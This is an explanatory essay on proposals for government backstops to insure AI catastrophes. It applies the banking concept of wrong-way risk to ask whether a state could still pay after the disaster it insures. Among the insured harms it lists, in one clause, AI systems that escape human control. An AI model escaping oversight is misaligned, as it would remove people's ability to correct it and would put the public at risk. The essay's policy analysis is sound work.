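# Can a State Pay for the AI Catastrophe It Insures?

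## Public insurance for AI catastrophes and the assumption that the state can pay

A backstop is a government promise to pay catastrophe losses above what private insurers and the industry cover. Governments have made such promises for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and since 2024 researchers, insurers and a policy institute have proposed one for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It would address harms such as biological attacks that AI makes easier, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. The proposals assume that the state will be able to pay the claims. But a catastrophe large enough to trigger the promise may also damage the tax revenue, credit and public offices the state needs to pay them, a problem known in finance as wrong-way risk. How much AI harm a state can insure depends on how much the catastrophe would weaken its ability to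 pay.

### How a layered guarantee works

Most of the proposals borrow from the US regime for nuclear accidents, which dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe its three layers of cover in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Ordinary insurers pay first, up to about $500 million. The nuclear power industry then pays collectively, up to about $13 billion, and the government pays the rest. Insurers call such a stack a tower, and the loss at which a layer starts to pay is its attachment point. By their account, if an accident did $20 billion of harm, insurers would pay the first $0.5 billion, the industry the next $13 billion, and the government the last $6.5 billion. The public layer's attachment point is therefore about $13.5 billion.

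Reactor operators owe the $13 billion as a retrospective premium, which firms in an industry pay only after one of them has caused a large loss. They do not set the money aside in advance, so the arrangement costs them little in years without such a loss. It also gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants, since every operator will share the cost of the others' accidents.

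*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, compares this regime with two later ones. Insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay. They stopped offering terrorism cover in Britain after the IRA bombings of 1992 and 1993, and in the United States after the attacks of September 2001. In all three cases, insurers agreed to cover the lower layers of losses once the government had taken on the top layer.

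### Why developers and their insurers fall short

A backstop matters more because the firms that build AI cannot pay for a large enough harm. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes, so owing them does not deter it. Take a firm with $50 billion of assets that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm to others is $1 billion, but the firm can lose no more than its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A precaution that removed the risk for $200 million would save society five times its price, but a firm that looked only at its own losses would not buy it.

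Competition may make this worse. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests that the developers that most underestimate the risk are likely to be the most successful. He proposes compulsory insurance, which replaces a large, uncertain cost after a catastrophe with a definite premium before it.

That remedy needs insurers willing to sell cover. In October 2026, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that cover in the billions for the largest AI companies "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The quotation comes from the version Hindustan Times published as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The sums below show the gap between what insurers sell and what they might have to pay.

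| Cover or loss | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla, limit per customer | $25 million | CSIS |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, limit per customer | $50 million | CSIS |
| Munich Re, limit for errors by AI models | $50 million | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks, from press reports | up to $300 million | CSIS |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | CSIS |
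| Catastrophe that would strain the whole private market | low tens of billions | Trout and colleagues |
| Potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies, in the view of specialist insurers | tens, perhaps hundreds, of billions | Hindustan Times |

Insurers limit cover for a single buyer to between $25 million and $300 million. Trout and colleagues think a catastrophe causing insured losses in the low tens of billions of dollars across the whole market would strain private capacity without exceeding it. They also expect cover for individual enterprises to reach billions of dollars by 2030, provided insurers pool their data and agree on standards.

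Many insurers are now preparing to stop covering AI risk. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, they had filed 2,369 exclusions of generative AI from general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026. A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, which it may never use. AIG, for example, has filed but has said it has no current plans to use the option. Most AI risk still falls under policies that neither expressly cover it nor exclude it, which the industry calls silent cover.

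Insurers hesitate to cover AI because many customers could suffer losses together, a problem that more data would only partly solve. Insurers can promise to pay out far more than they hold because their customers' losses mostly happen at different times. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across lines of insurance.

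Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised the same doubt in its share offering documents, which it filed on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. In a passage that National Law Review quotes, the company warned that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and such a warning protects the issuer if a catastrophe occurs. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how much insurers can cover, though it agrees with what brokers and insurers say about their own market.

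The case for government insurance starts from the claim that the government is already an implicit insurer. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that a government cannot credibly promise to leave disaster victims without relief or to let a critical industry fail. Firms that expect a rescue take less care or buy less insurance, a problem known as charity hazard. A formal guarantee would at least let the state set its terms in advance. Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, duties of disclosure and premiums. They add that the state could give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce.

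They also make an economic case, estimating that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years, as insurers cancelled cover, firms stopped adopting AI and investors pulled out. As a precedent, they cite the months after September 2001, when the loss of terrorism cover grounded aircraft and halted large building projects until the federal government intervened.

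### Three proposals

The earliest of the three is Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program. Any developer training a model above a set threshold of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with the run's estimated risk and help fund safety research. A government agency would judge how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate their probabilities in a survey. In return for the fees, the government would indemnify developers, paying the damages they owe. Trout prefers this to reinsurance, in which the state insures the insurers, because it lets the government influence developers' incentives directly.

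Trout was partly answering Gabriel Weil, a law professor who had proposed that courts award extra damages when a developer causes a smaller harm of a kind correlated with an uninsurable one. Weil's scheme has the advantage of charging developers while they can still pay. Trout objects that it may violate constitutional due process and that courts would estimate the correlations erratically. He also doubts that suitable smaller harms will be easy to find, and suspects that developers would rather invest in lawyers than in safety.

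The compulsory private insurance proposed in Trout's companion paper would sit below the indemnity programme. Trout would make developers, and nobody else in the supply chain, liable for catastrophic AI events whether or not they were at fault, up to a legal cap. He does not specify the amount at which private cover should end and public cover begin. He says that a cap much above, for example, $200 billion would probably make developers less active without making them more careful. That sum is several times the size of the catastrophe that would strain private insurers on the 2026 estimate, so if lawmakers set the cap near it, the state would start paying long before losses reached the cap.

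By July 2026 Trout had joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and he is the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Its 37 authors include staff of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though authorship does not commit them to every claim. AIUC sells AI insurance and would benefit from a public layer above its own. Most of the report concerns everyday losses. In the part on catastrophes, which they call preliminary, Trout and colleagues combine four elements:

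- a mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own, through which the leading AI companies would insure one another;
- catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their principal, which then pays claims, if a defined disaster occurs;
- a special liability law that spreads what a bankrupt developer still owes across the rest of the industry;
- a government backstop over everything else.

They expect the bonds to contribute little, since such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover. For the backstop, they prefer the nuclear model to the US terrorism programme, which they describe as a straight subsidy that has made policyholders less careful.

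CSIS adopts this preference and argues that Congress should prepare a layered backstop but hold it back until there is a national database of AI incidents and a map of the losses that businesses cannot insure. Without loss data, the institute argues, legislators would be guessing at the size of the guarantee. It also says federal money should sit above the industry's capital and never replace it, so that developers and insurers keep a stake in preventing losses.

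The statute would also have to define which model failures count, how large the combined loss must be, and who certifies that the threshold has been passed. CSIS cites as a warning the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack that caused it about $1.4 billion of damage was an act of war. They settled only in 2024. An AI catastrophe would be harder to certify than a nuclear one. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, but businesses have built the same few AI models into millions of processes that no single agency oversees.

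CSIS incorrectly says the AIUC report sketches an AI insurance tower with roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. In the report's text, the $500 million is private cover for nuclear power, which also has a $13 billion industry layer. The low tens of billions is the size of catastrophe that would strain private insurers. The report does include an AI tower, but the caption describes its proportions as illustrative. Neither document derives an attachment point for AI from the nuclear figures.

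The agreement among the three proposals is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Trout wrote the first, led the second and supplied much of the third's design. Political interest has come mainly from the industry, and Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials have called for a US government backstop. China has gone furthest in organising state support for AI insurance. In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines for a national system of risk reserves to back insurance for AI and other favoured technologies. According to CSIS, the scheme is meant to speed up adoption, which is different from promising to pay for catastrophes.

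### The case that the market will cope

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading American scholars of insurance law, wrote in May 2026 that concerns about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", as quoted by CSIS. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risk. Since 2025, several insurers have begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI without public help, which gives their view some support.

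Abraham and Sharkey's precedent, cyber insurance, fits ordinary losses better than catastrophic ones. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and it grew as insurers collected claims from many separate breaches. Insurers can learn to price chatbot errors and faulty code in the same way and still be unable to pay for one failure that strikes thousands of customers at once.

A backstop can have drawbacks even if it never pays out. CSIS overlooks this when it replies that, if the optimists are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. A guarantee can make firms less careful even in years without a claim, a fault that Trout and colleagues find in the terrorism programme. And after decades without a payout, no one would know whether the guarantor could have paid.

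### Where the state's own ability to pay runs out

All three proposals place the government at the top because it can pay when nobody else can. Trout limits that claim in the first footnote of his indemnity paper. He supports public insurance partly because collecting contributions beforehand lowers what a disaster will cost the government, but he concedes that this reason fails for existential risks because governments are judgment-proof against those too. Trout and colleagues likewise accept that no institution can insure against extinction, though they think covering lesser risks correlated with it may help control it.

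A state plainly cannot pay for extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or claim, but a public AI layer would exist to cover far smaller losses. Trout and colleagues define societal-scale risks as those with direct losses of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. For comparison, they put the health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone. They use a scenario of $100 billion in damage and several trillion in lost output to argue for a guarantee, but the same lost output would shrink the income that the government taxes to honour it. A state could become unable to pay in full, on time or in money that holds its value while nearly all of its citizens were alive and many of them had claims. None of the three proposals addresses how large a loss would have to be for this to happen.

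## Measuring a guarantee whose backer weakens as claims grow

Banks face the same problem when a trading partner might go bankrupt while owing them money, and they have developed ways to measure it. A bank's exposure to a counterparty (the other party to a contract) is what the bank would lose if the counterparty failed and paid nothing. Many of these contracts are derivatives, whose value depends on a market price, so the exposure changes daily. Wrong-way risk means that the exposure tends to be largest when the counterparty is weakest, while right-way risk means that the counterparty grows stronger as it owes more.

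### General and specific wrong-way risk

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, defines two kinds of wrong-way risk in *Counterparty credit risk* (2026). Wrong-way risk is general when the probability that counterparties default is positively correlated with general market risk factors, such as interest rates. It is specific when the exposure to one counterparty is positively correlated with that counterparty's own probability of default because of the nature of the transactions with it.

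The committee's capital rules, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes, give the example of a company that sells put options on its own stock. A put option lets its holder sell a share at a price agreed in advance, so it gains value as the share price falls. Suppose the shares trade at $100 and the company sells a bank the right to sell them at $80. If the price then falls to $10, the company owes the bank $70 a share, but after a 90 percent fall in its share price it may be close to bankruptcy and unable to pay. A call option is a right to buy at an agreed price, so it gains value as the share price rises. *Wrong-Way Risk Models* (Vrins, 2016) uses a call on the counterparty's own stock to illustrate right-way risk, since the counterparty owes most when its share price is high.

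For large catastrophes, an AI backstop carries specific wrong-way risk. The same event that obliged the state to pay would also damage its revenue, so the link comes from the terms of the promise and would exist even in calm markets. The Basel Committee's main test for specific wrong-way risk would not cover the backstop, because it requires a legal connection such as ownership, and a government need not own any AI company. But the committee also asks banks to consider classifying the risk as specific when a counterparty is "significantly economically dependent on its underlying exposure". A government whose tax base would shrink in the catastrophe it insures fits that description.

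A state could face a moderate AI claim during a recession unrelated to AI, which would be general wrong-way risk. Claims for everyday errors would probably rise as businesses used more AI, but if that use also raised output and tax revenue, the state would have more money to pay them. The same guarantee could therefore carry right-way risk for small claims and wrong-way risk for large ones.

The label "specific" changes how a bank must measure its exposure. Where a legal connection exists, the BIS rules require the bank to value an option on a company's shares as if that company had already defaulted. The same rule for a state backstop would require estimating what the state could pay assuming the catastrophe had already happened.

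The guidelines are also relevant to Trout's argument that the state is already an implicit insurer. The Basel Committee tells banks never to treat implied support as equal to a written guarantee, and to assess how likely, willing and able the supporter is to step in. A statute that turned an expected rescue into a legal promise would make the state more willing to pay, but would not by itself increase its capacity to do so.

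### Pricing a debtor's possible default

Banks express the danger of default as a price, the credit valuation adjustment. It is the amount by which a bank marks down a contract because the counterparty may fail to honour it. Brigo and Vrins (2016), in *Disentangling wrong-way risk*, define it as the market value of the losses the bank expects if the counterparty defaults before the contract ends. *Accelerated Computations of Sensitivities for xVA* (2022) lists three components: the probability of default, the expected exposure, and the loss given default, which is the percentage of the exposure that the bank fails to recover. If default and exposure are independent, the bank can multiply them:

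adjustment = probability of default × expected exposure × loss given default

For a contract that lasts several years, the bank does this for each period, discounts the results to today's money and adds them up.

The formula can misstate the expected loss when default and exposure are not independent. In an invented example, a counterparty will owe a bank $10 million in half of all possible outcomes and nothing in the other half. It fails in 2 percent of outcomes, and the bank then recovers nothing. The average exposure is $5 million, so the formula gives an adjustment of $100,000. But the expected loss is $200,000 if every failure falls in the half where the counterparty owes $10 million, and zero if every failure falls in the other half. The probability of default and the average exposure are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine the expected loss.

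The bank therefore needs the exposure conditioned on default, meaning the average amount the counterparty owes in the outcomes where it defaults. For each date, Brigo and Vrins's general formula uses the exposure expected if the counterparty defaults on that date. The bank can drop this condition only if exposure and default are independent.

Banks seldom know the conditional exposure. Kenyon and Green (2016), in *Option-Based Pricing of Wrong Way Risk for CVA*, call the link between credit and exposure "critical and largely opaque", because nobody trades a credit instrument whose payout depends on the exposure. They start from the worst case that the known figures allow, in which the overall probability of default is unchanged but defaults happen only in the scenarios with the highest exposures. *Wrong-Way Bounds in Counterparty Credit Risk Management* (2015) generalizes the problem to one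 where an analyst knows how each risk behaves separately and searches for the most damaging way to combine them. Regulators could use the result to judge how cautious a bank's own assumptions are.

Kenyon and Green consider the pure worst case unrealistic for ordinary counterparties because it makes default certain in the scenarios with the highest exposures. They replace it with a milder version that limits how much the probability of default can vary between scenarios, then pairs the highest probabilities with the highest exposures. Their objection is weaker for a state that has insured AI catastrophes, because it would be reasonable to assume that the state almost certainly couldn't pay a $100 trillion loss in full.

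### Turlakov's model of tail events

Many models of wrong-way risk rely on linear correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line across all observations. In *Wrong-way risk in credit and funding valuation adjustments*, Turlakov (2012) argues that correlations can shift the centre of a distribution but poorly describe its tails, where extreme events lie. Correlations between different kinds of asset are also unstable and hard to estimate, and they may depend on the period over which one measures them. Turlakov observes that credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, tend to move with government interest rates over one or two years, but their immediate correlation changes sign with the stage of the economic cycle.

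He therefore puts the disaster into the calculation explicitly. A bank starts with its ordinary estimate of the exposure, then works out what the exposure would be if a government defaulted on its debt and markets lurched. It combines the two according to how likely the government's default is, given that the counterparty has defaulted:

exposure given default = P(G|C) × stressed exposure + (1 − P(G|C)) × ordinary exposure

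Here G is the government's default and C is the counterparty's. Turlakov writes P(G|C), the probability of G given C, as λ × P(G), where P(G) is the overall probability of G. The multiplier λ is the coupling ratio. It equals 1 if the two defaults are independent and 0 if they never happen together, and it can be much larger than 1 for a big bank closely tied to its government. He suggests rough ratios of 1, 10 and 100 for counterparties with low, medium and high wrong-way risk.

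Turlakov takes P(G) from the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. He also adds a factor that shrinks the correction as the government approaches default, because by then market prices will reflect part of the damage.

Turlakov's main example is a ten-year interest-rate swap in which a bank pays a fixed rate and receives a floating one. When rates rise, the counterparty owes the bank more. Default protection costs 300 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year on the counterparty and 200 on the government. Turlakov assumes that a government default would move interest rates by 500 basis points. Adding this scenario raises the credit valuation adjustment from 7.8 to 12.7 basis points a year, or from $78,000 to $127,000 on a $100 million swap. For a bank that receives the fixed rate, the same scenario carries right-way risk and lowers the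 adjustment from 2.8 to 2.4 basis points.

Turlakov calculated these figures with a coupling ratio of 1, which means the government's default makes the counterparty no more likely to fail. The 4.9 basis point increase therefore comes entirely from including a disaster that the ordinary model leaves out. The correction in his formula is proportional to the ratio, so a ratio of 2 would make the increase about 9.8 basis points. The example therefore understates the cost for any counterparty that the disaster would also weaken.

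The answer also depends heavily on the scenario. For a five-year currency swap with a company in Brazil, Turlakov assumes that a government default would cut the currency's value by 40 percent, which raises the adjustment only from 82 to 87 basis points. He applies the same method to funding, since a bank may have to borrow more just as lenders start charging it more. On the ten-year swap, if the bank's borrowing margin doubles in the disaster, the funding cost rises from 2.55 to 2.96 basis points. A state that had to borrow to pay claims would face a similar risk.

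Turlakov calls calibrating any such model for a large and varied portfolio "nearly impossible" and would begin with scenarios based on experience and selected historical data. An analyst of AI catastrophes would have even less experience and data to draw on. Credit default swaps give a market estimate of how likely a government is to default, but they do not isolate defaults that an AI catastrophe would cause.

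### From a swap to a guarantee

When Turlakov's model is applied to an AI backstop, the catastrophe replaces the government's default, and the government becomes the debtor. The coupling ratio is then the probability that the state cannot pay if the catastrophe happens, divided by the overall probability that it cannot pay.

A state may also be able to pay part of what it owes, so a measure of the guarantee needs amounts as well as probabilities. Let L be the loss and K(L) the payment capacity left after it. Payment capacity means what the state can pay claimants in real terms and in time to be of use, once it has met more urgent needs. The state pays whichever is smaller, the loss or the capacity, so its average annual payment is

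E[min(L, K(L))]

where E stands for the average over all possible years, weighted by their probability. If capacity were the same whatever happened, only the size of the loss would limit the payment. Wrong-way risk enters because K depends on L.

This example uses invented probabilities and capacities. Losses come in four classes, from $100 billion in class A to $100 trillion in class D, with at most one loss a year. For simplicity, the state owes the whole loss, with no insurers or industry pool paying first. In one version, the state can always pay up to $5 trillion. In the other, that capacity falls to $2 trillion after a class C loss and to zero after a class D loss.

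| Class | Loss | Annual probability | Expected loss a year | Average payment, fixed capacity | Average payment, falling capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | 1% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| B | $1 trillion | 0.2% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| C | $10 trillion | 0.05% | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| D | $100 trillion | 0.01% | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $0 |
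| All | | 1.26% | $18 billion | $6 billion | $4 billion |

The state pays $14 billion a year less than the expected loss. Of that gap, $12 billion arises because even a fixed capacity of $5 trillion cannot fully cover the two largest classes. The other $2 billion comes from wrong-way risk and equals a third of what a state with fixed capacity would pay. In class C, wrong-way risk reduces what claimants receive from 50 cents to 20 cents per dollar of loss. Whether a state could still pay $2 trillion after a class C catastrophe depends on how the catastrophe affects its revenue, emergency spending and credit.

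The split between wrong-way risk and size depends on how much the state could pay in an ordinary year. Suppose it could pay $20 trillion then, but would have the same $2 trillion left after a class C loss and nothing after class D. If its capacity stayed fixed, it would pay an average of $10 billion a year, but because these losses reduce its capacity, it would still pay only $4 billion. Wrong-way risk would now account for $6 billion of the gap and size for $8 billion. The wealthier a state is in ordinary years, the more its wealth can overstate what claimants would receive.

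Average capacity is no better as a guide. Because classes C and D are so rare, the average over all years in the original example is $4.998 trillion, and using that figure in place of K(L) gives a payment of almost exactly $6 billion. A bank makes the same error when it uses average exposure without conditioning on default.

Past data would probably not reveal the mistake. A century of records would have about a 94 percent chance of containing no loss in class C or D, and in such a record the state's capacity would never change. An analyst would then find no correlation between losses and capacity, even though capacity would collapse in the largest catastrophes. Turlakov's distrust of linear correlation is more justified here than for swaps, because banks at least have daily swap prices.

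To calculate the coupling ratio, suppose the state cannot pay what it owes in full in 0.2 percent of all years. Classes C and D account for 0.06 percentage points of this. Unrelated causes, such as wars or debt crises, account for the other 0.14 points, in years without an AI claim. Some AI claim arises in 1.26 percent of years, so the probability that the state cannot pay in full, given a claim, is 0.06 divided by 1.26, or about 4.8 percent. Dividing this by 0.2 percent gives a coupling ratio of about 24. Given a loss in class C or D, the state is certain to fall short, and the ratio is 500, compared with Turlakov's rough rating of 100 for high wrong-way risk.

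The ratio has a weakness as a measure of wrong-way risk, because it would be just as high if capacity stayed at $5 trillion, which also falls short of $10 trillion. It shows how heavily the state's failures to pay are concentrated in catastrophes. Unlike the expected payment, however, it cannot distinguish a state that the catastrophe has weakened from one whose capacity was always too small.

Assuming that the state's ability to pay is independent of the size of the loss would greatly understate the average shortfall. Multiplying the 0.2 percent chance of inability to pay by the expected loss of $18 billion gives $36 million a year, even if the state pays nothing in those cases. The true shortfall in the example is $14 billion, almost 400 times as much. Kenyon and Green's worst case comes much closer. Placing the whole 0.2 percent on the largest losses covers classes D and C and part of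 class B, which gives a shortfall of $16.4 billion if the state then pays nothing.

These averages also give a dollar the same weight in every year. People who have just lived through a $10 trillion catastrophe would need each dollar more than before. Wrong-way risk reduces payments in those years, so the average loss of $2 billion understates the harm to claimants.

### How much cover is worth buying

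Insurance theory traditionally assumed that the insurer always pays. On that assumption, a cautious buyer should insure the whole loss if the price is fair, meaning equal to the average claim. Neil Doherty and Harris Schlesinger dropped the assumption in 1990. *Optimal Reinsurance under Endogenous Default and Background Risk* (Liang, Ren and Zou, 2025) quotes their conclusion that a nonzero probability of default "renders most of the standard insurance results invalid".

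The reason is clearest in an earlier model, from Schlesinger and Schulenburg's *Risk Aversion and the Purchase of Risky Insurance* (1987). A buyer may suffer no loss, a loss that the insurer pays, or an equal loss that the insurer does not pay. In the unpaid case, the buyer loses both the property and the premium, and so ends up worse off than without insurance. More cover means a higher premium, which makes this worst outcome worse. The buyer should therefore insure the whole loss only if the price is fair and the insurer is certain to pay.

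Greater caution can even lead people to buy less cover. In Schlesinger and Schulenburg's numerical example, the premium is 30 percent above the average payment. If the insurer always pays, the best level of cover rises from 52 to 95 percent of the loss as the buyer becomes more risk-averse. If the insurer fails to pay one claim in ten, the best level rises to about 77 percent and then falls, because the most cautious buyers care most about the outcome in which they lose everything. Schlesinger and Schulenburg warn against making too much of this reversal, because it appeared only at levels of risk aversion far above those thought realistic and because they considered the chances of non-payment they used too high. Their finding that full cover is a poor purchase doesn't depend on such high risk aversion or such high chances of non-payment.

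In these models the insurer fails at random, with a probability that does not depend on how much it has promised. In *Optimal insurance with counterparty default risk* (Biffis and Millossovich, 2011), the loss itself can cause the default. The insurer fails when the promised payment exceeds its assets plus the premium, and bankruptcy costs may then consume part of what remains. Without these costs, the buyer receives the smaller of the promised payment and the insurer's resources, which is the same rule as min(L, K(L)).

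Biffis and Millossovich add that the insurer may default when the buyer is already poor, for example in a catastrophe, when a large loss may reduce the wealth of both. In several of the cases they study, the buyer does best to insure medium losses and bear the smallest and largest itself. Bearing small losses saves money on premiums, which the buyer can hold in reserve for times when the insurer is more likely to fail. Bearing the largest avoids paying for promises that the insurer would probably break. They suggest that this may help explain why companies and insurers leave so much of their own catastrophe risk uninsured.

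Liang and colleagues derive the best contract for an insurer that buys cover from a reinsurer with uncertain reserves, when the payout can depend on those reserves as well as on the loss. The contract starts to pay above a deductible, and its payout is capped at the reinsurer's available resources, including the premium, so the reinsurer never defaults on it. With a higher cap, the insurer would be paying for cover that the reinsurer could not deliver. If the reinsurer is certain to have no reserves of its own, the insurer should buy nothing, since it could at most get back its own premium.

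A contract of this kind requires someone to verify the reserves after the loss, for example from audited accounts. Liang and colleagues also examine the more common contract, whose terms depend on the loss alone. The best version of that contract has several layers, and the reinsurer may default on it. But they assume here that reserves are independent of the loss, which rules out wrong-way risk, so their first result is the better guide to a backstop.

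In the four-class example, a guarantee capped at $2 trillion would pay an average of $1 billion a year for class A, $2 billion for class B and $1 billion for class C. It would fail in class D and pay nothing, because the state would have nothing left. The total is $4 billion a year, the same as with no cap. Raising the cap from $2 trillion to $100 trillion would add nothing to what claimants receive, so premiums charged for the difference would buy no cover. The useful limit is what the state could pay after the catastrophe, which may be far below what it could pay today.

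This theory treats an insurer as a firm that fails when its assets run out. A government's capacity to pay is harder to measure, because a government can raise taxes, borrow or create money, and may be able to pay late or in part where a firm would go bankrupt. The theory also allows for outside help. Biffis and Millossovich give government guarantees as one reason a buyer might stay solvent through a catastrophe, and they cite the US terrorism programme as a case where such guarantees are still essential. A buyer insured by the government itself could not count on a government guarantee as a second source of help.

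The theory also assumes that the buyer suffers when the insurer fails to pay. Under Trout's indemnity programme, the developer would pay the fee, but most of the unpaid harm would fall on the public. A judgment-proof developer would therefore have little reason to check whether the state could pay, or to buy less cover if it couldn't, so legislators would have to set the limit on cover themselves.

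## How a catastrophe raises the state's bill and cuts its revenue and credit

An AI catastrophe would raise the state's bill because the companies that should pay before the state would be losing money in the same event. Tax revenue would then fall while other emergency spending rose, and the state would have to borrow the difference.

### When the industry cannot pay its share

Suppose an AI insurance tower includes retrospective premiums like those in the nuclear model. In this invented example, insurers pay the first $10 billion, six developers then owe $10 billion each, and the state pays everything above $70 billion. A $100 billion catastrophe should cost the state $30 billion. But if the developer responsible goes bankrupt and two others cannot pay, the developers contribute only $30 billion. If the state fills the gap, it pays $60 billion, twice what it planned, and its effective attachment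 point falls from $70 billion to $40 billion.

The law could instead make the claimants bear the gap. If Trout is right that a government cannot credibly refuse relief to disaster victims, the state would probably pay much of it anyway. The gap adds proportionally less to the state's bill when losses are larger. With a $1 trillion loss, the same three defaults would raise the bill from $930 billion to $960 billion, about 3 percent.

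The surviving developers might struggle to pay because a disaster at one company would hurt them all. Trout and colleagues expect an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to damage every frontier AI company, and they warn that a catastrophic failure could trigger a stock sell-off and tighten credit. A developer that spends more than it earns needs investors' money to pay a large premium. If it were worth $1 trillion, it could raise $10 billion by selling new shares worth 1 percent of its value. If its share price fell 90 percent, it would have to sell shares worth 10 percent of its value to raise the same amount, and investors would know that it might owe more. Reactor operators are in a stronger position because customers keep buying electricity after an accident at someone else's plant, unless regulators shut the other reactors too.

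American insurers already pay a levy of this kind. When an insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays its customers' claims, usually up to about $300,000 each. *Insurance Guaranty Funds* (Abramson, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that liquidators hand over only 33 cents for each dollar of the failed company's assets. The funds charge most of the rest to the surviving insurers, in proportion to their shares of the state's market in the year or two before the insolvency.

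Abramson and colleagues examined 48 insolvencies of home insurers between 2000 and 2016. They compared each surviving insurer's business in the states where the failed company had operated with its business elsewhere. Survivors' premiums in the affected states fell relative to the other states by 6.5 percent a year once the failing company was in distress, and by 10.5 percent a year after it entered liquidation. Survivors also became more likely to leave the affected states.

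An insurer that shrinks before another insurer becomes insolvent reduces its levy, which depends on its market share. It also avoids taking on more risk in places where it may soon have to pay the other company's claims. After the insolvency, the total it owes is fixed, but most states cap each year's payment at 1 to 2 percent of that year's premiums and carry the rest forward, so an insurer that sells less can pay more slowly.

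Surviving insurers retreated in the same way when a company had failed because of accounting errors or poor management, so natural disasters, which often cause these failures, cannot alone explain the retreat. Premiums fell more than twice as much in states that did not let insurers deduct part of the levy from their taxes. In New York, the only state that collects contributions in advance, insolvencies had no significant effect. One state is a small sample, but the result fits the explanation that the levy causes the retreat.

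An AI levy could have similar effects. Developers might cut back when businesses most needed their services, and annual caps would delay payment to claimants. Tax deductions would ease the levy's burden only by moving part of the cost back to the government.

The comparison has limits. A home insurer can leave Florida and keep operating in Ohio, but an AI developer that sells everywhere has fewer places to go. Legislators could also fix each developer's share in advance, much as nuclear operators owe a premium for each reactor, so that losing customers would not reduce the bill. Abramson and colleagues studied mostly healthy surviving insurers, which avoided or delayed the levy but did not default on it. An AI catastrophe could weaken every company that owed the levy, and only money set aside beforehand, outside the economy at risk, would avoid that danger.

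### The lost output in a $100 billion disaster

Trout and colleagues' scenario of $100 billion in direct damage and several trillion in lost output rests largely on comparisons with two hypothetical cyberattacks.

In *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario*, Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues (2014) imagine that an insider hides a flaw in a routine update of database software that most large companies use. For 15 months, the flaw adds small errors to their data and backups. Even after the supplier repairs the software, nobody knows which records to trust, and businesses and consumers lose confidence in computers. Ruffle and colleagues fed assumed shocks to productivity, confidence and consumption into a model of the world economy. In the model, world output over five years fell by $4.5 trillion in the standard version of the scenario and by $15 trillion in the most extreme one.

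The researchers describe the exercise as a stress test, not a prediction. Experts put the chance of such an event at roughly 1 percent a year, but the researchers did not determine that figure rigorously. The total depends on the assumed fall in confidence.

The other comparison is a cyberattack on the US power grid, described in *Business blackout* (2015) by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the same Cambridge research centre. Disabling 50 generators in the northeastern United States would cause a blackout of about four days and cost the economy $243 billion, Fortune (2015) reported. Disabling twice as many would cost $1 trillion, or about 6 percent of US output at the time. Lloyd's and Cambridge later estimated that an attack on a major payment system would cost the world $3.5 trillion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack*.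 Because all three estimates come from the same centre, their broad agreement adds little evidence that they are right.

None of these figures is a multi-trillion-dollar estimate for the United States alone, but the first can be scaled to produce one. The losses that Ruffle and colleagues calculated equal 8 to 26 percent of one year's world output. If the United States lost the same share of its own annual output, which Trout and colleagues take to be $30 trillion, it would lose between $2.4 trillion and $7.8 trillion over five years.

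Another rough calculation gives a similar result. Trout and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI could raise US output by up to 5.4 percent over ten years. If that gain built up evenly and a catastrophe stopped all of it for five years, the country would lose about $2.4 trillion. This is close to a worst case because it uses the top of the IMF's range and assumes businesses gain nothing from AI for all five years.

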